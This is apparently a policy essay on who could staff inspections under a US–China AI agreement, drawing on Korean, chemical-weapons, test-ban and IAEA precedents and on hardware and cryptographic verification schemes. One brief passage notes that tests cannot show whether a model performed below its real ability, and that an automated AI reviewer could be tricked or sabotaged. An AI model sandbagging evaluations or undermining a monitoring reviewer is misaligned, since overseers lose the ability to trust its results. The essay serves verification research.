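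On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced it was suspending the inspections in the South. By mid-June all the teams had withdrawn to the border area. A year later the UN Command also stopped observing the ban on new weapons, after the US Secretary of State said that American nuclear warheads would go to South Korea. The commission remained as a small symbolic presence.

The American negotiator and scholar Fred Iklé thought the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea was neither neutral nor supervisory, since communist states had half the votes and North Korea could block access. The lack of access probably did more damage, because even an all-Swedish team would have seen only the trains that North Korea chose to show it. But the even split meant that the commission couldn't report an obstruction as its own finding. If the United States nominated Japan and China nominated Pakistan to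 inspect AI companies, a definition of "neutral" like the one used in Korea would admit both, and they might disagree just as often.

### Treaties that exclude the parties' own nationals

Later treaties took a simpler approach to their most contentious inspections by barring citizens of both the state that requests the inspection and the state that receives it from the team. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies this rule to challenge inspections. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 applies it to on-site inspections, which would look for evidence of a suspected test. Teams under the test-ban treaty may have up to 40 members, not counting extra staff for drilling.

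The rule stops the accuser from judging its own accusation, and the accused from influencing the team from within. But it applies only to citizenship. If the United States requested an inspection in China, the team could include Russians, as well as nationals of US intelligence partners such as Britain and Australia.

Both treaties let the requesting state send an observer, who may be one of its own citizens or someone from a third state. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the observer can stay in touch with the requesting state's embassy and make recommendations to the inspection team. The team must keep her informed but doesn't have to follow her advice. Her presence therefore helps the relying state judge whether the inspectors did a serious job.

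The host may refuse the observer, though both treaties say that it should normally accept her, and any refusal goes into the inspection report. The inspection continues without her, so a host that fears espionage can still keep a rival's official out. The requesting state would then have to rely entirely on the inspection team.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997. The test-ban treaty has not entered into force, so its inspectors have only held exercises, including large ones in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014. Governments have therefore accepted the rule against using nationals of the accusing and accused states on paper, but it has never been tested in a dispute where one great power accused another.

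The rule would also matter much more in an agreement with only two members. In a worldwide treaty, it would exclude two nationalities from each team and leave more than 150 others. In a US–China agreement, every inspector would have to come from a country outside the agreement, and the two governments would have to persuade those countries to take part.

AI companies also rent computing power abroad, so the suspected country and the host country may differ. The Federation of American Scientists points out that under the test-ban treaty, a member state must cooperate with an inspection on its territory even if another state is the suspect. Suppose the United States suspected a Chinese company of running a forbidden training job in Malaysia. A rule on inspectors' nationality worded like the treaty's would exclude Americans and Chinese from the team but allow Malaysians, who might not want to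 find that a large customer had broken the rules.

### Norway inspects a bomb it may not learn to build

Nuclear disarmament has a similar expertise problem. States without nuclear weapons want to confirm that others are dismantling theirs, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids them to seek or receive help in making a bomb. An inspector who doesn't know how a warhead works may not recognise a fake, and a host can't lawfully teach her enough to be sure a warhead is real.

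Britain and Norway began to study this question in 2007. They swapped roles for an exercise in Norway in June 2009. Norwegians played the hosts, from an invented nuclear-armed country called Torland, and Britons played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. The inspectors followed a mock bomb through its dismantlement, using seals, cameras and radiation measurements. The bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so nobody could leak a real design. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how a host can admit visitors to a sensitive weapons site.

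The two countries also worked together on a detector that would give only a yes-or-no answer about what a container held. Norway helped design procedures for inspecting nuclear weapons, although its experts could not lawfully learn how to make them. The two countries concluded that a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them could cooperate on such work and still control the risk of spreading weapons knowledge.

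Researchers at King's College London ran simulations in which students played inspectors and hosts. Bowen, Elbahtimy, Hobbs and Moran discuss them in *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2018) and argue that confidence in an inspection depends on how people judge each other as well as on technical measurements. A host who delays access for a good safety reason may seem to be hiding something. The students had no careers or national secrets at risk, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how Chinese and American officials would act.

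Britain and Norway are also NATO allies, and Britain chose its partner. Their exercises are good evidence that inspectors can do useful work without the host's expertise, but the exercises did not test whether a suspicious host would admit such inspectors or whether a suspicious rival would believe them. AI inspection also differs because almost every country with capable AI engineers wants its own AI industry, whereas Norway had promised never to build a nuclear weapon. A neutral inspector might keep an American company's methods from China and still pass them to a start-up at home.

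### Which countries are neutral about AI?

The United States and China have not published a list of countries whose inspectors they would both accept. China could object to inspectors from any U.S. ally, which would rule out most of Europe, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. The United States would probably reject Russians and nationals of other close partners of China. That leaves countries with substantial ties to both.

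| Country | What might worry Beijing | What might worry Washington | Experience of training large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | American AI companies have research offices in Zurich | A free trade agreement with China | A public model with 70 billion parameters, released in 2025 |
| Singapore | It hosts US Navy ships | Chinese technology companies have large offices there | Mostly models adapted from American and Chinese ones |
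| United Arab Emirates | It hosts US forces and buys American chips on American conditions | Its leading AI company, G42, used to have close Chinese ties | A model with 180 billion parameters, released in 2023 |
| India | A disputed border with China, and security cooperation with the United States | Russian weapons purchases and membership of BRICS with China | Limited at home, but many Indian researchers work in the United States |
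| Brazil | Its companies rely heavily on American cloud services | Membership of BRICS, and China is its largest trading partner | Little at this scale |

A government could cite any of these ties to refuse an inspector from that country, though none of them shows that the inspector would be biased. A government that wanted to delay inspections could find a reason to refuse inspectors from every country listed.

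Neutrality also changes over time. Sweden inspected in Korea as a neutral and was one of the eight non-aligned states at the test-ban talks, but it joined NATO in 2024. Czechoslovakia's participation in the Korean commission ended in 1993 and Poland's in 1995, according to Dodis, the Swiss diplomatic documents project. Poland and the Czech Republic, one of Czechoslovakia's successor states, joined NATO in 1999. An AI agreement that named its neutral countries would need a way to replace them.

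Chip supply gives Washington leverage over most candidates. Even the Swiss model ran on Nvidia chips. The abandoned 2025 rule on model weights would also have limited chip purchases, exempting 18 close partners but none of the five countries in the table. Beijing could reasonably worry that a government waiting for a large shipment of chips would hesitate to let its citizens report an American violation. China could put pressure on the same government through trade.

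If a neutral inspectorate kept its records on cloud servers run by Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba or Huawei, it would be storing one party's secrets with a company from the other. It would probably need its own computers, and would still have to buy the chips for them from an outside supplier.

### Do neutral inspectors have the experience?

Some do. A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

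operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. The Swiss model, Apertus, has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^24 operations. That is a fifth of what the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier could perform in 90 days. By the same estimate, the Emirati model, Falcon 180B, took about 4 × 10^24. Both exceed the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Engineers from these two countries have therefore run the kind of job that such a treaty would ban, although Falcon's developers ran theirs on Amazon's cloud.

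Experience with the most advanced models is much more concentrated. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from European ones. "Notable" is a broader category than "most advanced", so probably even fewer countries than the count suggests have people who have trained a frontier model.

AI researchers often work outside their country of citizenship. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and reported in 2025 that 87 still did. At DeepSeek, by contrast, more than half the researchers had studied and worked only in China, according to a 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution. A rule that excluded American and Chinese citizens would therefore remove most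 of the leading Chinese developers' workforce and a large part of the American developers' workforce.

The experts who remained would include Europeans, Indians and Canadians, many of whom learned the work at an American company. A Swiss engineer who spent five years at Google would be neutral by citizenship, but she might own Google shares, have friends on the team she inspects and hope to return. China could object to her employment history even if it accepted her citizenship. None of these studies counts the people from uncommitted countries who have run a frontier training job, and an inspectorate would need that number before promising to use only neutral staff.

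### Training neutrals, or giving them shared tools

Neutral inspectors may not need frontier AI experience for much of the work. For example, electrical engineers and auditors could check a declared number of chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the IAEA's strongest inspection system. That system relies on international staff, although they also receive tips from national intelligence agencies.

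An inspectorate could train people for the harder work, as UNMOVIC did with a month-long course for its recruits. A month would be enough to teach an experienced programmer to read a scheduling log, but not to judge unfamiliar research. Baker suggests starting with a limited inspection system that governments can expand later, which would give neutral inspectors a few years of practice counting chips before they had to examine research.

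Training the inspectors could create a new dispute. The best teachers work for the companies that the inspectors would later visit, and most of those companies are American or Chinese. If American engineers taught every course, Beijing might suspect them of recruiting students as spies or teaching them to look for Chinese methods of evasion. The two governments could approve a course with teachers from both countries, but they would have to keep updating it as the technology changed.

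Tools that both sides build could reduce the expertise inspectors need. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose special devices in data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre that could check confidential records without revealing them. They consider putting that data centre on neutral ground. They think serious investment could make such a system possible within a few years. In War on the Rocks, Daley imagines a jointly run technical secretariat that compares authenticated records of chip use with chip inventories and asks for access when it finds a discrepancy.

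With tools like these, a neutral inspector could install the device, check its seals and report the result without understanding every step of a training run. The United States and China would each rely on their own engineers to examine the device's design, and on the neutral inspector to notice if someone tampered with it or connected the chips to something else. A device that measures total computation wouldn't help the inspector much in verifying a ban on research.

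Someone would also have to repair the device. If only its designers could do that, American and Chinese technicians would return to each other's data centres with tools. Technicians with that kind of access reportedly put the hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays. The two governments could instead let neutral technicians replace a faulty device with a sealed spare, and have engineers from both countries examine the faulty one together outside the data centre.

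## Can limits on what inspectors see make nationality matter less?

A technician who reads one agreed number off a sealed meter learns the same thing whether she is Swiss, American or Chinese. If an inspection revealed only whether the host was complying, the host would have little reason to care who carried it out. Real inspections reveal more than that, so a host has two things to weigh:

expected harm = chance that the inspector passes on what she learns × value of what she learns

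A nationality rule lowers the chance that an inspector reports what she sees, and limits on access lower the value of the secrets she is exposed to. Suppose a host expects a rival's official to report everything she sees and expects a neutral inspector to do so one time in five. If the visit exposes secrets worth 100 units, choosing the neutral inspector reduces the host's expected loss by 80 units. If covers and devices cut the exposure to 5 units, the same choice reduces it by only 4.

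These limits disadvantage the state that relies on the inspector's report, because whatever the host hides from her is also hidden from that state.

### Covers, escorts and secrecy agreements

The older methods of limiting collateral information apply to the inspectors themselves. None of the ones described below stops hackers from breaking into the inspectorate's computers or a government from studying reports it is entitled to read.

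| Measure | Leak it blocks | Leak it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Covered equipment and closed rooms | Sight of anything the host has marked as sensitive | Whatever the host forgot to cover |
| Escorts | Wandering, tampering and private talks with staff | What the inspector remembers from the agreed route |
| Equipment that the host supplies or both sides check | Hidden recorders and transmitters | Memory |
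| Ban on removing notes and devices | Copied files and long lists of figures | A secret short enough to remember |
| Ban on secondment | Routine reports to an employer at home | A secret arrangement with a government |
| Limits on later employment | A quick move to a competitor with fresh secrets | Private advice, or a debriefing by officials |
| Secrecy agreements with sanctions | Careless talk and sales to companies | Disclosures that the inspector's own government wants |

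The Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules on managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present, which keeps a company's recipes from the inspectors. It may also let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms in a sensitive building instead of opening them all. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it withheld is unrelated to the suspected violation.

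Random checks by inspectors would suit a cap on training. A forbidden run on thousands of chips would occupy many racks, so inspectors who checked the logs of a few would probably find it. Random checks would work less well against forbidden research, because a research plan might sit in one folder, which they would probably miss.

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the evidence on how managed access works in practice comes from other cases. In 2015 the IAEA wanted dust samples from Parchin, an Iranian military site where it suspected past work related to nuclear weapons. Iran announced that September that its own technicians had taken the samples without IAEA inspectors present. The agency had monitored the process and vouched for the samples, and its analysis found two particles of processed uranium, too few to support a conclusion. Members of the US Congress still complained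 that Iran was inspecting itself. Keeping inspectors of every nationality away from the sampling met Iran's worry about spies but gave its critics a new reason to doubt the result. Brazil's panels around its centrifuges caused less trouble in the end, because inspectors could still weigh and sample the uranium themselves.

Controlling equipment involves a similar trade-off. Chemical inspectors bring instruments from an approved list, and the host may examine them at the border and exclude any that don't match their description. The host's own staff take photographs when the inspectors ask for them. If the host also supplied the instruments, it could be sure they held no hidden transmitter, but the inspectors would have to worry about false readings. Notebooks are harder to control because the convention gives inspectors' papers the same protection as a diplomat's. The host can't read them,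 but it can ask for copies of the data collected about its site.

An inspector who carries no devices may learn little in a data centre. Harack and colleagues think it "exceedingly unlikely" that human senses alone would detect highly sensitive information, because a visitor would see the layout, the chips and the connections between them, which are what she came to check. That seems right for a chip count, but less so where a developer treats the connections as secret, as Google did with the systems described in the files Linwei Ding stole. Even then, a glance at the cables would reveal much less than the design documents. The argument doesn't apply to an inspector who interviews researchers.

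### What happens to an inspector who talks?

The Chemical Weapons Convention's annex on confidential information requires each OPCW staff member to sign a secrecy agreement that lasts through their employment and for five years afterwards. The OPCW must also notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to see confidential information about that state, whether the employee is a visiting inspector or an analyst at headquarters. Under such a rule, Iraq would have known in advance that Roger Richter, an American, was about to work on its file at the IAEA. The annex doesn't explicitly give the state a right to refuse, but the state has time to object.

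If there are signs of a leak, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate, and must discipline any employee who broke the rules. In a serious case, the Director-General may also waive the employee's immunity so that a court can try them. The organisation itself isn't liable for leaks by its staff. A special commission considers cases that involve both a member state and the organisation.

These sanctions are weakest against the leak a rival fears most, an inspector passing secrets to her own government. If a Chinese inspector went home and told her government how an American developer trains its models, the inspectorate could dismiss her and waive her immunity, but her government would be unlikely to hand over someone who had just helped it. An American who reported to Washington would be just as safe. The threat of sanctions is more serious for a career inspector who wants to keep her job,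 or for one who sells a secret to a company without her government's approval.

Most AI secrets would lose their value before a five-year confidentiality obligation expired. A ban on working for AI developers after service would also help, because an engineer can use what she learned without disclosing it. But based on salary estimates by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, a two-year ban would cost a senior engineer at least $1 million, minus whatever she earned elsewhere. An inspectorate that wanted good engineers would probably have to pay them during the ban.

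### The detector with two lamps

Inspectors of nuclear warheads need a measurement that the host can't let them see. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and a full record of them could reveal something about the weapon's design. An information barrier puts the detector and a small computer inside a shielded case. The computer compares the measurement with agreed values and shows the inspector only a green or red light. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on equipment of this kind to check whether a container held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium, but they never put it into routine use.

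The inspector has to trust that the green lamp reflects what is in the container, while the host has to trust that the device isn't storing or transmitting the secret measurement. Either side could tamper with the device if left alone with it. The host also won't let the inspector take it away after it has measured a real warhead.

Extra copies of the measuring device can solve part of the problem. Suppose the two sides build ten identical devices and the host keeps them overnight. In the morning the inspector picks one at random to measure the warhead and takes the other nine home to dismantle. The device used on the warhead never leaves the host's site. A host that had rigged one device would escape detection only if the inspector picked that device for the measurement, a one-in-ten chance. If the host had rigged two or more, the inspector would take at least one of them home. The method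 works only if engineers who take a device apart can recognise an alteration, which is a reason to build it from simple parts.

Yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot if inspectors may keep asking questions. In the earlier example, a rival's intelligence service estimated that a data centre held between 60,000 and 120,000 chips. Asking whether it held more than 90,000 would halve that range, and five more questions, each halving what remained, would leave a range of fewer than 1,000 chips. An agreement would have to fix the questions, and how often inspectors may ask them, before the first inspection.

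### Rerunning a developer's work in private

For AI, Harack and colleagues propose a system that would check a developer's computations and release only the result. It relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string calculated from a file, often only 32 bytes long even when the file holds two terabytes of model weights. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The system would work in four steps:

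1. While the developer's chips run, trusted hardware calculates commitments for the code, data and parameters in use.
2. The developer later sends the files, encrypted, to a separate data centre that both states have built and secured together.
3. Computers there recalculate the strings. If they match, the files are the ones the developer actually used.
4. Programs check the files against the agreement's rules and give both states the result.

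The relying state could add secret tests of its own, which the developer couldn't prepare for. Neither state would see the other's material. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes the general method, in which one party runs a program on its private data and the other sees only the answer but can be certain that the right program ran on the right data.

The shared data centre wouldn't have to check every job. A cheat could split a large training run into a thousand small jobs, but Harack and colleagues expect random checks to catch a major violation like this. If those jobs made up 5 per cent of all the jobs a data centre ran, the chance that n random checks would miss them all would be about 0.95^n, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 59. Checkers who sampled one of the jobs would still have to recognise that it belonged to something larger.

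Either the AI chips themselves or new devices in the network that connects them could produce the commitments. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing", which protects data from outsiders while the chip works on it and can prove which program ran. The network devices would record a commitment for everything that passes through them. Harack and colleagues think narrow-purpose devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy, because they don't need the most advanced manufacturing. Adding new monitoring features to the chips themselves would take years, and engineers can't check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

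*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device of the second kind, which taps a cluster's network traffic and processes it for later checking. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a whole system that would disclose only information agreed in advance, and invites critics to attack the design on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

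Specialists disagree about how close such systems are. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened while revealing nothing about a model's weights or data. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order" and doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. Both views can be correct, because a proof may be mathematically sound and still depend on a chip that an intelligence agency can open. The proof also covers only the computations that the hardware recorded, so someone has to check that no cable bypasses the device.

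Scher and Thiergart also discuss a much simpler measure. Inspectors could group chips into sets of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each set and only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry text answers to users' questions, but it would be too slow for the sets to train a large model together. During training, chips exchange corrections that can be as large as the model itself. At one gigabit per second, sending two terabytes of corrections takes about four and a half hours, so a run with 100,000 such exchanges would last about 50 years. Developers can compress the corrections or send them less often, and Scher and Thiergart list progress in these methods among the main difficulties for verification. But an inspector could check the links without reading any code, and would learn very little about what the chips were doing.

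### Who builds a device that both sides trust?

Verification devices shift some of the worry about inspectors' nationality to the companies that make the equipment. To rely on confidential computing on an Nvidia chip, China would have to trust an American product, and Washington would have to trust a Chinese one if the chip came from Huawei. Harack and colleagues suggest running both of their approaches in parallel so that the result doesn't depend on a single source of trust. They also suggest that the two sides manufacture the simpler devices together, or test them without opening them.

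*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, has twelve authors, including scholars working in China, Britain and the United States. It turns general goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check, then discusses three complementary approaches to verification: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. The names suggest that the first relies mostly on people, the second on technical proofs and the third on monitored hardware. If so, an inspector's nationality would matter most in the first approach, and the origin of the equipment would matter most in the third.

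Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do verification research that both would trust. They note that some mechanisms are more mature than others, and that putting them into practice will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and companies. Their paper shows that experts from both sides can agree on a list of options, which is much easier than getting two security services to approve a device. American developers also have an interest in this work. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from the major companies asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

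### Can the host check what the inspectors kept?

In War on the Rocks, Daley proposes a requirement called filterability. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from all other information, both technically and institutionally, instead of relying only on inspectors' promises to ignore what they don't need. The host should also be able to verify what the system collected, retained and disclosed.

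Earlier inspections failed this test at different points. In the CargoScan dispute, the Soviets objected to how the Americans would store X-ray tapes, which is a question of retention. UNSCOM couldn't tell what three governments did with the recordings it gave them, and reportedly didn't know that its camera relays were collecting army communications.

A one-way information barrier whose memory is erased while both sides watch could come close to meeting the requirement. Daley considers it a matter of conjecture whether monitoring of large AI clusters could meet it against a determined state. A rival can piece together more from a regular series of reports than from any single report, so filterability has to cover the whole series.

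The agreed question can also go out of date. If developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing, a run that stays under the cap may produce the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent. The device would still report that the run was below the limit. The two governments would have to decide on a new limit, and to do that they would want to know much more about the research.

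### Judgements that don't fit a yes or no

Suppose an agreement requires developers to test each model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before release. Running the tests in a shared data centre could confirm that the right model took 500 agreed tests and passed fewer than 100, but it couldn't show whether the tests were hard enough, whether the model performed below its real ability, or whether the developer had dismissed a warning from its own staff. Scher and Thiergart point out that the science of testing AI models is at an early stage, so many important properties may be impossible to verify even with secure equipment.

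Someone with enough context has to judge whether the testing was adequate. Harack and colleagues call this person an assessor, and have them examine code, data and models inside a tightly controlled facility. States could use automated checks for ordinary cases and call in assessors only when the results were ambiguous. Far fewer people would then see a developer's secrets. But the assessors would still see the most sensitive material in the most contested cases, so both governments would care a great deal about who they were.

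An AI system could do some of the reading instead of human inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* describes automated reviewers that would search a company's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations. Inspectors would have to check that the review ran every time and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the reviewer. The two governments would also have to agree on whose AI system to use, as they would under whole-lab inspection.

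The same paper suggests that at least five employees from different parts of a company could regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. This would need no foreign visitors. But the signatories would live under the government they might have to accuse, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues more generally that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight.

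Devices in large data centres would also miss small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less computing capacity than eight advanced Nvidia chips provide. Researchers usually need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale, and monitors could detect those. Enforcing a ban on the small early experiments would still depend on interviews, informants and auditors.

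### Somebody still has to open the rack

Every hardware scheme needs human inspectors at the start. Harack and colleagues assume that both states inspect all the equipment and that continuous monitoring follows, with inspectors returning periodically to confirm that nothing has changed. American engineers would therefore have to examine devices in Chinese data centres, and Chinese engineers would have to examine devices in American ones, unless each side accepted someone else's findings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. It acknowledges that sovereignty, law and commerce may obstruct verification before technical limits do.

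Scheduling these visits before the developer loads any model or data could reduce the risk. A rival's engineers could examine the empty hall, its cables and its monitoring devices, and other inspectors could watch the seals afterwards. Harack and colleagues also want research on data centres built inside containers, which inspectors could examine before the host moved them to a secret location. Armed forces might accept such checks because the inspectors would not know where the containers were. Repairs would be harder to arrange, since a fault can appear while a secret model is running. The host would have to clear the machines before the visitors came in, and the relying state would want to know what had happened on them in the meantime.

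## How should an inspection team be put together?

Even the best monitoring devices need people to install and check them, so the United States and China will have to agree on who may enter each site. The relying state must be confident that the team would notice and report a violation, and the host must not lose more secrets to the team than it is prepared to lose. Each country would be both host and relying state, so a team design has to meet both requirements in each country.

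Some AI proposals do not settle who should staff an inspection team. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that "national or international inspectors" visit data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The Alva Myrdal Centre's plan for a new inspectorate leaves staffing for later work.

### Four kinds of team

The relying state has the most confidence in a team of its own nationals. In September 1991 a team that was about 90 per cent American raided two office buildings in Baghdad that US intelligence had identified. It found two progress reports on Iraq's nuclear weapons programme, which guided inspections for years. Kelley (2023), an American weapons engineer who twice served as a director of the IAEA's inspections in Iraq, describes the raids in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. He writes that virtually all the Americans on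 the early nuclear teams came from the intelligence units of the US Department of Energy. Iraq could not refuse them because it had lost a war, but China could refuse such a team under any agreement it signed voluntarily.

Other countries may also doubt a rival's inspectors. In 1991 the United States offered its Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which had several hundred specialists on call and its own aircraft with radiation sensors. The team was not sent, partly because it was too big and expensive. Kelley adds that a large all-American team would not have been credible, since the United States had led the war. Similarly, if American inspectors reported a violation in Shanghai, Washington would believe them, but the governments it asked to join in sanctions would have only one party's word.

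A team of neutral inspectors exposes the host to less risk, but the relying state may doubt their skill. In 2002 the IAEA's Iraq unit asked Germany for physicists who might become inspectors. Most of those who replied were young specialists in high-energy physics with no experience of engineering or weapons programmes. Kelley blames the badly worded request and Germany's poor handling of it. An AI inspectorate that asked neutral governments for "AI experts" could likewise get capable researchers who had never run a job on 10,000 chips.

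An international staff may include citizens of both rivals, but they all work for the inspectorate. The IAEA used its own employees for almost all of its 1993 visits to South Africa's former weapons sites because it was unhappy about losing control of the Iraq inspections. The visits went well, though South Africa had invited the inspectors and wanted them to succeed.

Kelley says the IAEA does no formal security vetting of its employees. He describes a 1995 interview with Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had defected to Jordan. Kamel demanded that the interpreter UNSCOM had brought leave the room, saying "He works for me!" An AI inspectorate would have no intelligence service of its own to run background checks. It could ask each government to vet its own citizens, but China would put little trust in American assurances that an American inspector was not a spy.

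No AI inspectorate exists yet to employ such a staff. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, rates mandatory hardware inventories for data centres as hard to achieve because they need a central body with the power to demand them. Building such a body takes time. Thorne (1992), a former member of the IAEA's Iraq unit, recalls that the unit began with three senior professionals and two clerical staff below its leadership. It grew quickly by borrowing people from governments, which is how American intelligence staff came to play a large part in it.

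A mixed team combines neutral inspectors with the rival's nationals and gives them different jobs. The Iraq inspections worked roughly this way, with IAEA staff accounting for nuclear material while specialists from a few governments investigated bomb design and uranium enrichment. The specialists often worked independently of the IAEA staff, so the inspectorate had less control than this division of work might suggest.

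### What the staffing clauses require

The IAEA's Statute makes "efficiency, technical competence, and integrity" the paramount consideration in hiring. Subject to that, the agency must consider its members' contributions and the importance of recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible, according to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025). The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* also puts competence first and geographical spread second. It forbids inspectors to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them.

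Neither clause sets national quotas or bars a rival's citizens. In June 2025 the IAEA's 1,136 regular professional staff included 98 Americans, 44 Russians and 39 Chinese. These figures cover the whole agency, so the mix among inspectors may differ. Americans were the largest group, at under 9 per cent, so a host could reject all of them and still leave the agency with over 90 per cent of its staff. An AI inspectorate hired for competence would be much less nationally mixed, because so many of the people who have trained the most advanced models are American or Chinese. The two aims of the clause would then conflict in almost every appointment.

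The chemical weapons clause allows only citizens of member states to serve as inspectors. In a treaty with two members, that rule would exclude citizens of neutral countries. If the drafters also copied the convention's rule for challenge inspections, which bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused state, nobody would qualify for those inspections. A US–China agreement would have to open the inspectorate to citizens of other countries.

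### Who was allowed to see a bomb design?

The IAEA's ordinary inspectors audit nuclear material, and few of them know how a bomb works. *South Africa* (2023) notes that the agency needed help from nuclear-weapon states to evaluate its data from Iraq. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans helping other countries to make a bomb, so the helpers could come only from the five states it recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. An engineer with a security clearance from one of the five would probably learn little new. Kelley therefore wants a standby group of cleared inspectors from those states.

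In Iraq the inspectors applied the same restriction to documents. They gave the full text of Iraq's declaration about its nuclear programme only to the five permanent members of the Security Council, all of which already had nuclear weapons. This didn't keep it secret, because a US Army unit later put uncensored parts of a draft on its website and the inspectorate had to ask for their removal.

Two participants describe the South African case differently. Kelley writes that he was the only vetted weapons engineer on the IAEA's payroll, and that he spent about 30 working days in the field investigating South Africa's claim to have built and destroyed its bombs. Dimitri Perricos, the Greek head of the team, gives his account in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from PNNL, an American government laboratory. He recalls that South Africa did not want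 weapons experts to see its design, and would admit only him and one person he chose from a nuclear-weapon state. But the records were in Afrikaans, so with the permission of the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, he took a Norwegian colleague who knew Dutch. They spent about four days in a vault, checking the records of what had gone into each bomb.

Neither Perricos nor his colleague came from a nuclear-weapon state, so the restriction was looser in practice than Kelley's account suggests. Both accounts can be true because the tasks were different. Someone who can read the language can match numbered parts to a list, but only a weapons engineer can judge whether the parts make sense as a bomb. An AI inspection could divide the work the same way, with neutral inspectors checking that the records are complete and specialists judging what the recorded experiments were for.

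Specialists may also be unable to explain their judgement. In 2004 Libya handed over bomb drawings it had received from Pakistan, and the IAEA sent Kelley and a French weapons engineer, who had one day to examine them. Their governments' secrecy rules forbade them to confirm or deny the drawings' accuracy, so they could report only that the parts shown were consistent with a type of nuclear weapon. Similarly, an American inspector at a Chinese AI developer might recognise a training method because her former employer in California secretly uses it. She couldn't tell her neutral colleagues how she knew without revealing the secret.

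The nuclear cases are a poor guide to what specialists would learn from an AI inspection. Kelley calls South Africa's bombs extremely elementary, so the United States had almost nothing to learn from them. An American or Chinese engineer who reads the code of a leading developer in the other country might find what companies at home are missing. The IAEA could also choose specialists from five countries, and in Libya it used a French expert alongside an American. An AI inspectorate would find most of its specialists in the United States and China, which fear each other.

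Some expertise will be found in more countries. The main experts on Iraq's uranium centrifuges came from Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, which jointly owned an enrichment company, and from the United States. Germany and the Netherlands have no nuclear weapons of their own. These inspectors knew which machines suppliers had shipped to Iraq and searched for them by serial number. Dutch or South Korean engineers, whose countries make chips or the machines that produce them, could probably trace AI chips in much the same way.

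### Sixty inspectors for 24 posts

To see how vetoes affect each kind of team, suppose the world has 60 qualified inspectors: 24 Americans, 21 Chinese and 15 from other countries. The United States and China each have four sites, and each site needs three inspectors, so there are 24 posts.

| Team | Posts filled if hosts accept everyone | If hosts veto a third of each group | If hosts reject all the rival's nationals but no neutrals |
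|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrals only | 15 (63%) | 10 (42%) | 15 (63%) |
| The rival's nationals | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| International staff who never inspect their own country | 24 | 24 | 15 (63%) |
| One neutral and two of the rival's nationals at each site | 24 | 24 | 8 (33%), or 15 if the spare neutrals step in |

There are too few neutrals to staff all eight sites, even before any veto. The 15 neutrals make five full teams, and the ten left after the veto make three, with one person left over. The table assumes that both hosts reject the same five. If China and the United States each rejected a different five, all 15 could still work in at least one of the two countries.

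If the United States and China inspect each other, 12 American inspectors are needed in China and 12 Chinese inspectors in the United States. The veto leaves 16 Americans and 14 Chinese, enough to fill every post. Mixed teams need eight Americans, eight Chinese and eight inspectors from neutral countries, and the veto leaves enough of each.

If both hosts reject all the rival's nationals, direct inspection stops and the other designs have to rely on the same 15 neutrals. Employing the Americans and Chinese as international civil servants makes no difference if hosts look only at passports. To fill all 24 posts with neutrals after a one-third veto, the inspectorate would need 36 neutrals, which is 21 more than exist.

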